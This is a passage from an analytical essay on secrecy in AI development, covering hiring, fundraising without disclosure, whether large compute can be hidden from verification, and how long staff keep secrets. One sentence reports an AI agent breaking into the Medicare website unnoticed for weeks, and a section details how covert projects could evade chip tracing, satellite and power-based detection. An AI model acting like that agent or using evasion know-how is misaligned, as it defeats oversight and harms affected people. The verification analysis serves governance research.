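The researcher's benefit is *w* + *bd*, where *b* is the value of each unit of publication to the researcher. The company earns Π if no competitor copies its product and a smaller amount, π, if one does. The probability of copying, *F*, rises with publication. After paying for equipment, *k*, the company has

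*S* = Π − *k* − *F*(Π − π)

left to cover the wage and its own profit. If the researcher could get *u* by working elsewhere and both sides bargain equally well, the wage is

*w* = ½(*S* − *bd* + *u*).

Publication lowers the wage because the researcher will accept less money and because copying becomes more likely, which leaves less money to share. The two sides choose whichever arrangement gives the largest total, *S* + *bd*. So they agree to publish a little more whenever the extra publication is worth more to the researcher than the profit the company expects to lose from it.

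As an invented example, suppose Π is $1 million, π is $200,000, equipment costs $300,000 and the researcher could get $150,000 elsewhere. Publishing is worth $50,000 to the researcher. If the work stays secret, a competitor has a 10% chance of copying the product.

| Arrangement | Chance of copying | Wage | Researcher's total benefit | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 10% | $385,000 | $385,000 | $235,000 |
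| Published, low risk | 15% | $340,000 | $390,000 | $240,000 |
| Published, high risk | 20% | $320,000 | $370,000 | $220,000 |

If publication raises the chance of copying to 15%, each side is $5,000 better off with publication, even though the researcher earns $45,000 less in wages. If it raises the chance to 20%, both prefer secrecy. Their preference switches at 16.25%, where the added expected loss from copying equals the $50,000 that publishing is worth to the researcher.

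A patent can reduce what a company loses by publishing, because it may stop competitors from using what they read and already discloses some of the same information. Gans and colleagues used this to explain why open science is most common in industries where patents are strong, such as pharmaceuticals. Between 1985 and 1997, scientists at the drug company Merck produced more than 10,000 publications, while scientists at the chip maker Intel produced 665. The two companies differ in many other ways, so the figures only illustrate the argument. In the 2013 version of their paper, Gans and colleagues wrote that stronger patent protection was likely to make companies more open, but in the journal version, *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge* (2017), they claimed only that it might do so under some conditions.

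A patent probably protects a new way of training AI less than it protects a drug. The owner of a drug patent can buy a competitor's pill and analyse it, but the owner of a patent on a training method would have to find out what a competitor had done inside the competitor's data centre. If the patent is hard to enforce, a company that publishes the method loses almost as much as it would without a patent.

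The model leaves out some advantages openness gives a company, including easier access to outside research. It also covers one researcher and one company that have already met, so it doesn't account for people who never apply because they haven't heard of the job.

### A worked example

Secrecy costs a project roughly *N* × *v* a year in pay, where *N* is the number of researchers and *v* is the amount each would pay to be able to publish. The project also has to count the cost of losing applicants. Secrecy is worth it only if the lead it protects is worth more than both costs combined.

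Suppose the team of twenty grows to fifty and pays each researcher $300,000 a year. Apart from the 18% that the median PhD candidate wanted, all the figures here are invented:

- **Pay:** 18% of $300,000 is $54,000, so fifty researchers cost an extra $2.7 million a year. Two years of secrecy cost $5.4 million.
- **Lost applicants:** secrecy delays each of the thirty new hires by six months. If each missing month costs the project $15,000 more in lost work than it saves in salary, the delays cost $2.7 million.
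- **Total:** $8.1 million.

If secrecy preserves a four-month lead, that lead has to bring in slightly more than $2 million a month for secrecy to be worth its cost. A small software company might well earn less than that from being first, in which case it should publish. A developer that expects $50 million a month from its lead should stay quiet, provided that secrecy preserves the lead. The short lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that a project can't count on four months.

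The formula treats everyone as the median candidate, but the cost depends on which people the project hires. If 24% of suitable candidates don't mind secrecy, the project needs to find about 125 suitable candidates to fill thirty posts without paying a premium. A secret project that can approach only forty would find about ten who don't mind, and would have to pay its other twenty hires enough to overcome their reluctance.

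A secret project may also have to pay a premium to researchers who would have joined without one. Suppose ten of its thirty researchers would accept secrecy for nothing, ten want an extra $54,000 a year and ten want an extra $150,000. If the project knew what each one required, it could pay $2.04 million a year in premiums. If it has to pay everyone the same premium, it must offer all thirty $150,000, for a total of $4.5 million a year.

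At very high salaries, the size of the premium depends on whether researchers value publishing at a fixed amount or a share of their pay. For a researcher on $5 million a year, a fixed $54,000 is about 1% of salary, while 18% is $900,000. For a team of fifty over two years, the premium would total $5.4 million in the first case and $90 million in the second. The survey can't show which is closer to the truth, because its respondents were PhD candidates about to take their first jobs. A fixed amount seems more plausible for people who publish mainly to get better offers later, since someone who earns millions already has a very good offer. Someone who wants to contribute to public knowledge might refuse both amounts.

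Shares in the company give researchers a financial interest in secrecy. If a researcher owns 0.5% of the company and values publishing at $54,000 a year, two years without publishing pay off for them once secrecy raises the company's value by $21.6 million, ignoring tax and dilution of their stake. A researcher who owns 0.01% would need an increase of $1.08 billion. An early employee of a start-up can therefore favor secrecy more than a new employee of a large company, even if they care equally about publishing. But shares motivate only people who believe they will be valuable, and a secret project has less evidence to show them.

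### Apple after it allowed publishing

Apple was an early test because it was rich and had a strong tradition of secrecy. In December 2015 a Harvard Business Review headline asked whether the company could attract top researchers if it kept their work secret. A year later Apple's director of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, said at a leading machine-learning conference that the company would let its researchers publish. In 2017 a paper by Apple researchers won one of the best-paper awards at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

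Apple later hired some very well-known people, including Ian Goodfellow, who joined from Google in 2019. Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images. The new rule may have made such hiring easier, but Apple also offered money, a senior post and products with a huge number of users. Salakhutdinov had joined only about two months before his announcement, so he may have accepted the job because Apple had promised him the change, or he may have accepted it before Apple had decided.

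Permission to publish didn't stop people from leaving. When Goodfellow left in 2022, he told colleagues it was because of Apple's rule on returning to the office. In July 2025 Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's large AI models, moved to Meta for a package that Bloomberg reported was worth more than $200 million. Spread over four years, that would be more than $50 million a year. Even a researcher who wanted 18% more pay to accept secrecy would find it hard to turn down such an offer from a secretive company for ordinary pay at an open one.

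### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google, by contrast, has restricted what its researchers publish. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff to hold back their results until the company had used them in products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month wait for papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. Researchers also had to convince more colleagues before they could publish a paper. One former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish could ruin a researcher's career.

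This is direct evidence that some researchers disliked the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules caused many of them to leave. A DeepMind researcher who moves to a start-up may instead want shares in it, more control over the work or a change of subject. A fair test would compare departures before and after the change with those from a similar laboratory that kept its old rules. That laboratory would be hard to find, since several companies became more secretive in the same years.

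A six-month delay also harms a researcher's career less than never publishing. The paper still adds to their reputation when it appears, although another group may publish the idea first. DeepMind's rules covered only some of its work, so they may not affect a candidate who wants to study protein structures.

The best-known departure from Meta followed a dispute about publishing. In October 2025 The Information reported that papers from FAIR, the company's long-term research laboratory, had to pass an additional review. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a strong supporter of open research, had considered stepping down partly because of the change. In November he announced that he was leaving to found a company.

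LeCun's public explanation was that he wanted to continue his research on systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He had argued for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was putting most of its effort into them. The publication rules may have added to his dissatisfaction, but the disagreement about research could have been enough by itself. After decades as a leading scientist, he also presumably had little need for more money. In the survey, people who cared less about money valued publishing more, and high pay is a weak incentive for such people to stay.

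In 2025 Meta was also offering researchers some of the largest pay packages ever reported, so it could attract people such as Pang while its rules annoyed existing staff. A company that judges its policy by the number of people it hires could miss this, because new staff may know different things from those who leave.

### DeepSeek's claim that openness attracts talent

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes detailed papers about its open-weight models. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that the company loses little by publishing, because keeping methods closed would not hold off competitors for long. He considered the team's accumulated experience better protection. He added that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that giving work away earns a company respect, which helps it attract people.

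Liang's reasoning fits the survey results on recognition. It also fits the calculation above, since secrecy can't be worthwhile if the lead it protects is very short. But he was describing his own company's policy, and employers usually present their choices in a good light. DeepSeek was already recruiting many recent graduates before it became famous. Liang said that its researchers could use the company's computers without asking for approval, which alone might persuade a young researcher to join.

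DeepSeek is also selective about what it discloses. Its researchers can get public credit for a method while the company withholds information about its training data and how people use its products. This may be enough to recruit researchers, because other specialists judge scientists by their methods.

### How Safe Superintelligence hired in secret

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest exception to the idea that good researchers won't join a secretive company. Sutskever founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Its roughly twenty employees joined even though it published no research and discouraged them from naming their employer.

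Little is known about why they joined, since they don't speak about their work. The company's focus on a single goal may appeal to people who dislike working on products. Early employees could also expect shares in a company that investors valued at billions of dollars. And many researchers would want to work with Sutskever whatever the rules. Candidates couldn't read anything from his new company, but they could read the papers that had largely earned him his reputation, including the one on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many computer scientists to take up neural networks.

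Studies of other start-ups suggest that able people will accept lower pay for work they find interesting. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports that high-ability graduates in start-ups earned roughly 20% less than similar graduates in established firms. These graduates valued independence and the chance to work on the newest technology, and start-ups had enough interested applicants to choose the best. A secret project can offer both independence and new technology, but applicants have to know that the project exists and believe that its technology is new.

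Its small size also makes secrecy easier. To hire twenty people, Sutskever could approach researchers he knew and choose those who didn't mind keeping their work secret. A company that needs several hundred would soon run out of such people and have to persuade strangers, many of whom would want to publish.

Safe Superintelligence has lost at least one important person. Gross left in mid-2025 for Meta, which had also tried to buy the company. He was more an investor and entrepreneur than a publishing scientist, so a ban on papers is unlikely to be why he left. His departure does show that a rich competitor can find and recruit people from a secretive company if they are already well known.

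The company's less famous employees may have trouble finding their next job. Someone who joins straight after a PhD and stays for five years will have no papers from that time, and may not be able to tell the next employer what they worked on. Former colleagues could vouch for them, and the company's reputation would help if it succeeded. If it failed without publishing anything, an outsider would struggle to tell whether they had done excellent work on a hard problem or achieved very little.

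## Can a project raise money without showing its work?

An investor has to judge a secretive company from outside, whereas a researcher who joins it sees its work on the first day. If the company explains its method to help the investor decide, it may give the method away.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay for it. The team of twenty can't freely show investors its training method, because an investor who understands it could pass it to another company.

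### Ways round Arrow's problem

Suppose the team asks for $100 million in return for 20% of its company. If the method works at full size, the company will be worth $2 billion and the investor's share $400 million. Otherwise the share will be worth nothing. The investor should therefore pay only if the chance of success is at least 25%. If the investor can't examine the work, and only one in ten such claims has turned out to be true, the share is worth $40 million on average and the investor should refuse, even if this team is right.

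The team could show the method to an expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the expert can tell whether the method works, the investor pays only for one that works. The team takes most of the risk, because it would struggle to prove that someone had copied the idea. Venture capital firms often refuse to sign these agreements because they hear similar ideas from many companies.

Paying in stages requires less trust. The investor could provide $10 million for a trial that will settle whether the method works, and the other $90 million only if it does. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the investor would pay an average of $19 million for something worth an average of $40 million. The deal makes sense if the chance of success is above about 3.2%.

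A team can demonstrate its results without revealing its method. Suppose an investor thinks the method has a 10% chance of working, and designs a test that a team with a working method passes 90% of the time and a team without one passes 10% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the method works to 50%, which is enough to justify the investment. But a team can cheat by using more computers than it admits, or by secretly sending the questions to another company's model. A careful investor would supply the data and the machines, disconnect the machines from the internet, and compare the result with that of a model trained in the ordinary way.

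Founders with a strong record may not need to show any evidence about the new method. If their earlier work persuades the investor that the chance of success is 30% instead of 10%, they can raise all the money at once.

Arrow's problem is also milder for a start-up than for an inventor who sells an idea and leaves. A venture capital firm that has heard the idea still needs people who can make it work, and the team already has them. If the firm refuses to pay, the team can take the idea to a competitor. Showing the idea to a large AI company is riskier, because its own researchers could use it.

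Safe Superintelligence raised money both on its founders' reputation and by letting an investor inspect its research. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced an investment in the company after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research" (NVIDIA, 2026). Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*.

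Nvidia's decision suggests that the research impressed it, but outsiders can't tell how much. Nvidia also sells chips, and the deal lets Safe Superintelligence use Nvidia's machines to increase its compute about tenfold. The Israeli business newspaper Globes wrote in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* that the money would probably return to Nvidia through chip purchases. Nvidia could therefore have good reason to invest even with some doubts about the research.

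### Which funders a project can tell in private

A project could raise $1 billion from ten investors at $100 million each and brief them all in private. Raising the same amount in $1,000 contributions would take a million people, whom the project could reach only through a public appeal.

A project can apply for a grant confidentially, but the foundation may send the proposal to outside reviewers and later publish the grant, which reveals that the project exists. MIRI could keep its results private partly because a few large donors already knew the organization. Volunteers are the hardest group to recruit in secret, because programmers can't improve code they aren't allowed to see.

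Founders with strong reputations can raise money privately from a few hundred people. More than 200 individuals invested in Discovery Loop, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Jennifer Doudna, according to Inc. Russia. The company said its AI agents had completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement to its models and infrastructure, but it did not disclose its valuation, its business model or when it would have a product. Many of its investors could judge the founders by their decades of published work, which most of the public could not do.

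### Start-ups that raised money before they had a product

Journalists and investors call many of these companies neolabs, which are start-ups usually founded by well-known researchers that put research before products. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code. Many therefore raised money without a product, but not in complete secrecy.

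Safe Superintelligence raised its first $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024, and reached its $32 billion valuation less than a year later. In *The Rise of NeoLabs*, Kotite and Rosenberg argue that investors cared less about what the company had demonstrated than about its team and its goal. Both are partners at Radical Ventures, which invests in such companies, so they know the business well but have an interest in defending it.

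The company has continued to attract money. Globes reports total funding of $7 billion and The Economist $8 billion, and its staff had grown to more than 50 by August 2026. But some of its investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said the company would launch its first model by the end of that month, but no public launch appears to have followed. Outsiders have no results to judge the research by, and a missed date alone doesn't mean it has failed.

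Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in February 2025, began in a similar way. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Future Nexus quotes the Financial Times writer Robin Wigglesworth, who was alarmed that investors would give so much to a founder who had disclosed no product, accounts or strategy. The investors may have learned more in private than Wigglesworth could see. But they also let Murati outvote the rest of the board, so they gave up the usual means of changing her plan if it disappointed them.

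The company has since shown much more of its work. It sells access to Tinker, a platform for fine-tuning models, and has released two generations of its own models. In November 2026 it launched Inkling 2 Small without publishing the weights. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, it planned to publish them a week later, after outside experts had finished testing the model's safety. The company reported that the model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That was higher than the scores of its earlier models but well below those of the leading models.

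Nvidia made a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines under a partnership that includes an effort to give companies and scientists wider access to open models. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan had ruled out venture capital because he expected investors to insist on proprietary code. Nvidia has less reason to do so, because anyone who downloads a model needs the kind of chips it sells to run it. Thinking Machines can also charge for fine-tuning a model that it gives away. An investor whose profit depended entirely on keeping a method secret would probably be less willing to fund a company that does this.

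Newer companies have raised money on even less. Ben Spector, a doctoral student at Stanford, sought investment in 2025 for a laboratory called Flapping Airplanes. According to The Lowdown Blog (2026), he had a new idea for training AI models and wanted to hire talented young researchers, but he had no traditional presentation, no product idea and no plan to make money soon.

Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion more later that year, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. It aims to train and run AI with less data and computing power. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, reports that what appears to be the same company is valued at $6 billion and still has nothing to sell. The second investment shows that investors became more confident, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the method works.

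### What a stock-market listing reveals

A company that sells shares to the public can't brief every buyer in confidence. It has to publish a prospectus with its accounts, its main risks and other information that would matter to an investor, and keep reporting after the sale. It generally doesn't have to explain its technical methods.

Anthropic went through this process in 2026. It had sent the US regulator a confidential draft by June, but parts of the draft had leaked by late September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*). The leak is unsurprising, because many people worked on the sale, which involved 22 banks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

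Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. The table is based on *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times).

| Subject | What the filing showed | What outsiders can do with it |
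|---|---|---|
| Finances | Revenue of $33.24 billion in nine months, and $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments | Competitors can estimate how long Anthropic can keep spending |
| Purchases and leases | Commitments of about $895.4 billion, including at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 | Competitors can estimate how much compute it expects to use |
| Customers | The five largest supplied about 25% of revenue; nearly half of all revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Anyone negotiating with Anthropic can see which companies it depends on |
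| Misuse | An estimated 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its rules | Regulators can ask why it didn't find them sooner |
| Control | The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote | Buyers can see that they will not be able to outvote the founders |

If the misuse estimate holds for the first nine months, those customers paid Anthropic between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. A private company would have had little reason to publish such a figure.

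The prospectus also described Anthropic's strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers using AI to improve AI to be the company's core plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Competitors can learn the company's direction from this, but not how to copy its work.

A company writes a prospectus to sell shares and to avoid lawsuits from disappointed buyers, so it is not a neutral account. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but thezvi thought it played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company.

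Disclosure can lower what investors are willing to pay. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of the company disclosing financial details at an investor event. A worldwide fall in AI shares may have contributed.

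Anthropic raised a record amount despite the fall in its valuation. It sold shares at $83 each for a total of $81.3 billion, and on 19 November trading opened at $111.50, which again valued the company at more than $2 trillion. It had set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), whom it could hardly have reached through private briefings.

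OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, although Parekh reported that it too had filed a confidential draft by June. Outsiders therefore know its finances mainly from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported an operating loss of $12.3 billion for the second quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted to focus on safety and the company's mission without the difficulties of being newly public.

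OpenAI can still show its accounts to chosen investors, but that hasn't guaranteed the money it wanted. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

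### Does secrecy limit the amount or select who gets it?

For sums up to several billion dollars, secrecy seems mainly to limit who can raise money. Sutskever, Murati and Dean had all held senior posts at leading AI companies. So had Yann LeCun, whose new company AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Spector was much less famous, but he came from a leading university and had a background that AI investors prized. S&P Global (2026) found a similar concentration across the market, with very large investments going to a select group of AI laboratories and small, early investments in specialised firms making up most of the rest.

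Raising larger sums appears to require more openness, at least about what a company's AI can do. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, roughly 18 times the highest reported total for Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic had not yet published its accounts, but investors could try its models and see that customers paid for them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Safe Superintelligence is younger and much smaller, and may not have asked for more.

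But a private company with spending commitments on Anthropic's scale would find it hard to pay for them without customers, and customers learn what its AI can do. A project that hid its AI's abilities would probably need a government or an extremely rich owner to provide that much money.

Researchers can't work out how often secret fundraising succeeds from the companies they know about. If 100 unknown teams approached investors and ten raised money, the public might hear about those ten and never learn that the other 90 existed. Any comparison between stealth and open start-ups has the same problem. Researchers would have to identify both groups before knowing which companies had succeeded, then compare firms with similar founders and technology. American start-ups that raise private money often file a short public notice called Form D, which could help researchers find some of the hidden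 companies, but not the teams that never raised anything.

The companies described here also raised their money during an investment boom. Investors competing to fund AI researchers may accept less evidence than they would a few years later. A secret project that expects to need several rounds of funding risks the boom ending before it has results to show.

The team of twenty, which has no famous founder, could ask one investor for $10 million, demonstrate the method on small problems that the investor chooses, and agree in advance on the full-scale result that would release the remaining $90 million. This would let the team keep the project secret from the public and the workings of the method secret from the investor.

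## Can a project that needs large amounts of hardware stay hidden?

If the team of twenty passes its trial, it will have $90 million for the full-size test. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the team could rent 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 150 days. It could use a data centre that a cloud company already runs, so it wouldn't have to build anything. The cloud company would know about the order, but people watching the building would see no change.

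Hiding what runs inside a known data centre is much easier than hiding the data centre itself, and AI companies often do it. OpenAI had o3 before announcing it in December 2024, and nobody could have learned this by looking at a data centre from the outside. Even the company running an AI system can miss what it does. OpenAI did not notice for weeks that its agent had broken into the Medicare website.

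Data centres and their power supplies are visible, as War on the Rocks points out, but an inspector needs a site's logs to learn what it has been used for. The owner can keep these private unless a law or an international agreement requires the owner to disclose them.

### Traces that outsiders can see

The largest sites are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), as of November, estimates that a site in New Carlisle used by Amazon and Anthropic can supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts (MW), and that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, can supply 946 MW. In September, Epoch AI had the same estimate for Colossus 2 but ranked it first among AI data centres in operation. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 probably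 has between 680 and 1,320 MW and may be the larger of the two sites.

Much smaller sites can also attract attention. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A site with 10,000 H100 chips would need about 10 MW, roughly 1% of Colossus 2's power capacity, and would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined whether anyone could find a site of that size in *How to Catch a GPU*, as part of a study of how governments might enforce limits on AI. They measured sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

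Chip orders are usually the earliest trace of a large project. The chip maker, the companies that assemble and resell the servers, and customs officials can each see part of an order. Few companies hold the most important records, because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and only three firms make the fast memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

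An order shows how many chips a buyer wants, but not what the chips will be used for. A cloud company that buys chips for a thousand ordinary customers looks much like one that buys them for a single secret project.

Records also miss chips that change hands illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred.

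Plans for large data centres can surprise governments too. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a Bloomberg investigation in which people who knew about American investigations had not heard of the planned sites in Xinjiang. They doubted that any organised network could supply one country with more than 100,000 restricted chips. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for China is almost three times that number, though many separate smugglers may have supplied those chips.

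Construction is visible to neighbours, builders and the officials who issue permits. Nondisclosure agreements can hide the developer's name from the public, but not the building. In August 2026 Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 large sites, which its researchers found through company announcements, permits, news reports and satellite images. It is still much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI had traced 78% of frontier chips to an owner, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten it had located the buildings for only 15%.

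That 15% understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Its coverage has also been uneven, and it estimated that an earlier dataset of chip clusters included only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. A new AI data centre can look like an ordinary one that stores websites and company files. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if the building is underground, instruments may reveal the digging but not its purpose.

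**A grid connection** gives the electricity company records of how much power the site's owners requested and when the site uses it. Regulators can ask for these records, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a foreign government might get them through spies. AI computers tend to draw the same power day and night, while an office uses much less at night. But telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines that can draw an estimated 10,275 MW in total, with the largest able to draw 500 MW. A steady demand for 10 MW is therefore a reason to look more closely, but doesn't prove that a site trains AI.

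**Heat and cooling equipment** are visible from above. Anyone can buy satellite pictures, and governments can take their own without the other country's consent. Aircraft and drones get sharper pictures but need access to the airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of different sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
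|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers, or large water-cooled machines | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled machines like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest site in the table stands out because small buildings rarely need so much cooling. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite pictures recognised every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

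The power needed for a given amount of computing is falling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW, and report that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continued, new chips could do the same computing with about 32 MW after three years and less than 10 MW after about five and a half. That amount of computing would then be much harder to spot, although the leading companies would presumably be using far more.

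Former colleagues, recruiters and competitors can see when staff leave. If twenty specialists in the same technique leave their jobs within a few months and stop publishing, someone may guess that they are working together. Soviet scientists made a similar guess when American papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing. The guess could be wrong, because researchers also leave to join a bank, start a company or take a long break. The electricians and cooling engineers who work on a large site also know it exists, though not necessarily what the computers will do.

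**Network traffic** is visible to a site's internet provider and sometimes to intelligence agencies. They can measure how much data enters and leaves, but encryption normally hides the content. Large transfers might be backups or video, and much of the communication in a training run stays inside the building.

Traffic is more useful for checking a site that inspectors already know. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every wire between the computers and the outside world. The devices would record a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later ask for the original data, confirm that it matches the hash and have a secure facility check it for forbidden work. The method works only if the owner cooperates and inspectors find all the wires.

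### How large a covert project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners didn't try to hide them. If the owners did, a search couldn't completely rule out sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten also expected further research to trace many of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, leaving about a million as a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. Nobody is likely to have all of these in one place, since a million H100s would need about 1,000 MW, as much as the New Carlisle site.

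The limit of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The analysis also left out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which could add to a hidden project's hardware.

A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the largest known data centre in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August of that year. At that rate, the largest site two years later would have about eleven times as much as the hidden one. The hidden project might still build a more capable model than the leaders had in 2024, because it could use better methods than were available then.

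The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has considered a much larger covert effort. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let only licensed customers buy AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the chips are in enormous data centres or appear in sales records.

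A supplement to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that both governments act competently, and they exclude the chance that someone discovers the project later. AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

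These estimates are for a government that can give orders to its companies and use its secret services. A private project without that help would probably manage much less.

Even a project of this size might make slow progress. AI Futures Project thinks that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research on better AI and so improve very quickly. In one version of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal AI research has about 100 million. If the same relation held across this 200-fold gap, the covert project would progress about 60 times more slowly than legal research. A reader objected that the covert project could use methods the agreement had banned, which might allow it to catch up.

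Estimates of how soon anyone would notice a hidden project are much vaguer. Koopmanschap and Barten considered which sites a search could detect, but not how long it would take. The AI Futures Project thinks a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very probably be discovered eventually. In its scenario, it takes the two governments until 2040 to become very confident that no such project exists, even with the help of reliable lie detectors and new ways to check what computers are doing. Neither technology is ready, so the date mainly reflects the group's guess about when they will be.

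Projects can also be found without satellites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) recommend combining suppliers' documents, public information, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. They note that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could reveal a project even if it spread its computers over many small sites.

### How long the staff might keep the secret

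The risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of people who know. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of revealing the secret in any year, the chance that nobody does so in *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, a figure invented for illustration. A secret that 50 people know would then have an 86% chance of lasting three years, but one that 1,500 people know would have a 1% chance. Half of all projects with 1,500 people would leak within about five and a half months, while half of those with 50 people would last almost fourteen years.

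These decisions are not independent, because if a project treats its staff badly or appears dangerous, many of them become more likely to talk at the same time. Suppose half of all projects have loyal staff, with a *p* of 0.01%, and the other half have unhappy staff, with a *p* of 0.19%. The average is still 0.1%, but a project with 1,500 people now has a 32% chance of keeping its secret for three years. Nearly all the projects that succeed have loyal staff. A project's leaders therefore can't learn much from an average leak rate unless they know how their own staff feel.

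The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate *p* from real secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three cases that insiders had exposed:

- the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years
- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after a cure was available
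- unreliable forensic work at the FBI, which a scientist there made public about six years after he began complaining to his superiors

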